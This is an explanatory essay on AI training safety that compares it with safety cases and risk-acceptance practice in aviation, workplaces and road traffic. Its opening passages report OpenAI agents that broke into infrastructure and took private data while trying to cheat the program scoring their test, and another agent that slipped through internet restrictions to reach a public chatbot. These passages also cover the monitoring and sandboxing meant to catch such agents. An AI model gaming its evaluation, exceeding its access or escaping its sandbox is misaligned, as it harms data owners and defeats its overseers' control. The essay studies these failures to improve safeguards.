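OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. Both results suggest that the missing barriers would have mattered. But OpenAI had tuned its monitoring after the event to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so the first result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack. In July, OpenAI had replayed a different model's past misbehaviour under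 a new monitor and reported that the monitor caught considerably more of it and missed only minor cases, but this was also a test on known failures.

The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It is less clear that any barrier kept the damage limited. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their test, and Greenblatt describes days of work towards that goal. Agents with the same access and a more harmful aim could have done far more damage.

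OpenAI then tightened its rules. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is fast for people, but the agents in July had needed only about four hours to find a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. In August, OpenAI kept many jobs paused until they met a stricter standard. But in September another agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

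By November OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm or raise the alarm. OpenAI now thinks developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of their sandboxes. These attacks can expose shared weaknesses before an accident does, although these models may overlook a weakness that a later model finds.

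### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, where companies traditionally make the case before a system enters service. The July agents did their damage during internal testing, so a review just before release would have come too late.

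On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and incident investigation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether the plan would be enough but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

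Writing a safety case can force a developer to state which barriers a training run depends on. In July, someone would have had to write down that the monitors were off. But a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. A public inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the fire hazard. An independent reviewer who can reject the case partly protects against this. OpenAI's decisions may go to its own advisory group and to a committee of its foundation's board, which is a weaker check than the approval a nuclear operator needs from a government regulator.

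### How much risk to accept

Anyone making a safety case has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. British law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that any worker should face, and one in 10,000 as the most that a workplace should impose on a member of the public.

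The rule works well for ordinary accidents, but for very rare ones it depends on estimates that nobody can check. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million a year and would prevent an accident that kills 1,000 people. If the accident has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening each year, the safeguard costs £100 million per life saved, and the employer could reasonably refuse it. If the chance is one in 1,000, it costs £1 million per life saved, and refusing would be indefensible. Fifty years without an accident would be unsurprising in either case.

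Robotaxi companies often use the average human driver as their standard. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* accepts this as a minimum but gives an extreme example to show why it isn't enough. In this example, driverless cars cut American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, killed by a car running a red light. Few people would accept that, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

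He therefore proposes several minimum requirements, and a car must meet each one regardless of how well it does on the others. They include obeying the rules of the road and not shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians. He also wants to count deaths per person as well as per mile, because cheap robotaxis may encourage people to travel more. If deaths per mile fell by 25% and travel rose by 40%, total deaths would rise by 5%. He sees no reason to wait for perfection once a car meets every requirement. He leaves open who sets each threshold, which is where most of the disagreement would be.

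### Aiming for zero

In 1997, Sweden's parliament rejected the idea that any number of road deaths is acceptable and adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured in traffic. The policy assumes that drivers will always make mistakes, and it makes the people who design and run the roads responsible for keeping those mistakes from killing anyone.

The clearest success came from putting steel cables down the middle of busy rural roads. Drivers often hit the cables, and the damage has to be repaired, but the cables keep cars out of oncoming traffic. Deaths on the rebuilt roads fell by roughly three-quarters or more.

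The national record is less conclusive. Sweden first aimed to halve its road deaths by 2007, but they had fallen only 13% by then, from 541 to 471. They dropped to 266 in 2010, and from 2019 to 2023 they stayed between 204 and 229 a year. Great Britain, which had aimed for a 40% cut in deaths and serious injuries, reduced its road deaths from 3,599 in 1997 to 1,850 in 2010. Both countries had cut deaths by about half by 2010, though only Sweden had a target of zero. Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015, aiming for no deaths by 2025, but its road deaths rose. The cables and lower speeds save lives, but there is little evidence that a target of zero saves more unless a government pays for these measures.

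Supporters reply that a target of zero deaths persuades governments to pay for prevention. They add that any other number implies the remaining deaths are acceptable, and that planners may stop looking for improvements when they reach it. Opponents answer that money spent on preventing the last few deaths in one place could save more lives elsewhere. If preventing one more road death costs £50 million and a hospital could save lives for £1 million each, spending the £50 million on roads saves 49 fewer lives than giving it to the hospital.

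A zero target can also make people hide failures. If a site pays a bonus for every month without a reported injury, workers have a reason to keep quiet about minor injuries, and managers lose the warnings they need to prevent a fatal one. Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty compared large British construction firms in 2017 and found slightly more deaths and serious injuries on sites with "zero accident" programmes than on sites without them. The difference was small and the firms differed in other ways, so the study doesn't show that the programmes caused the accidents, but it found no evidence that they helped.

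A target of zero is safer for road deaths than for minor injuries or near misses, because deaths are hard to hide. An AI agent's escape from its sandbox is much easier to hide, because outsiders may never learn of it unless the developer or a victim reports it.
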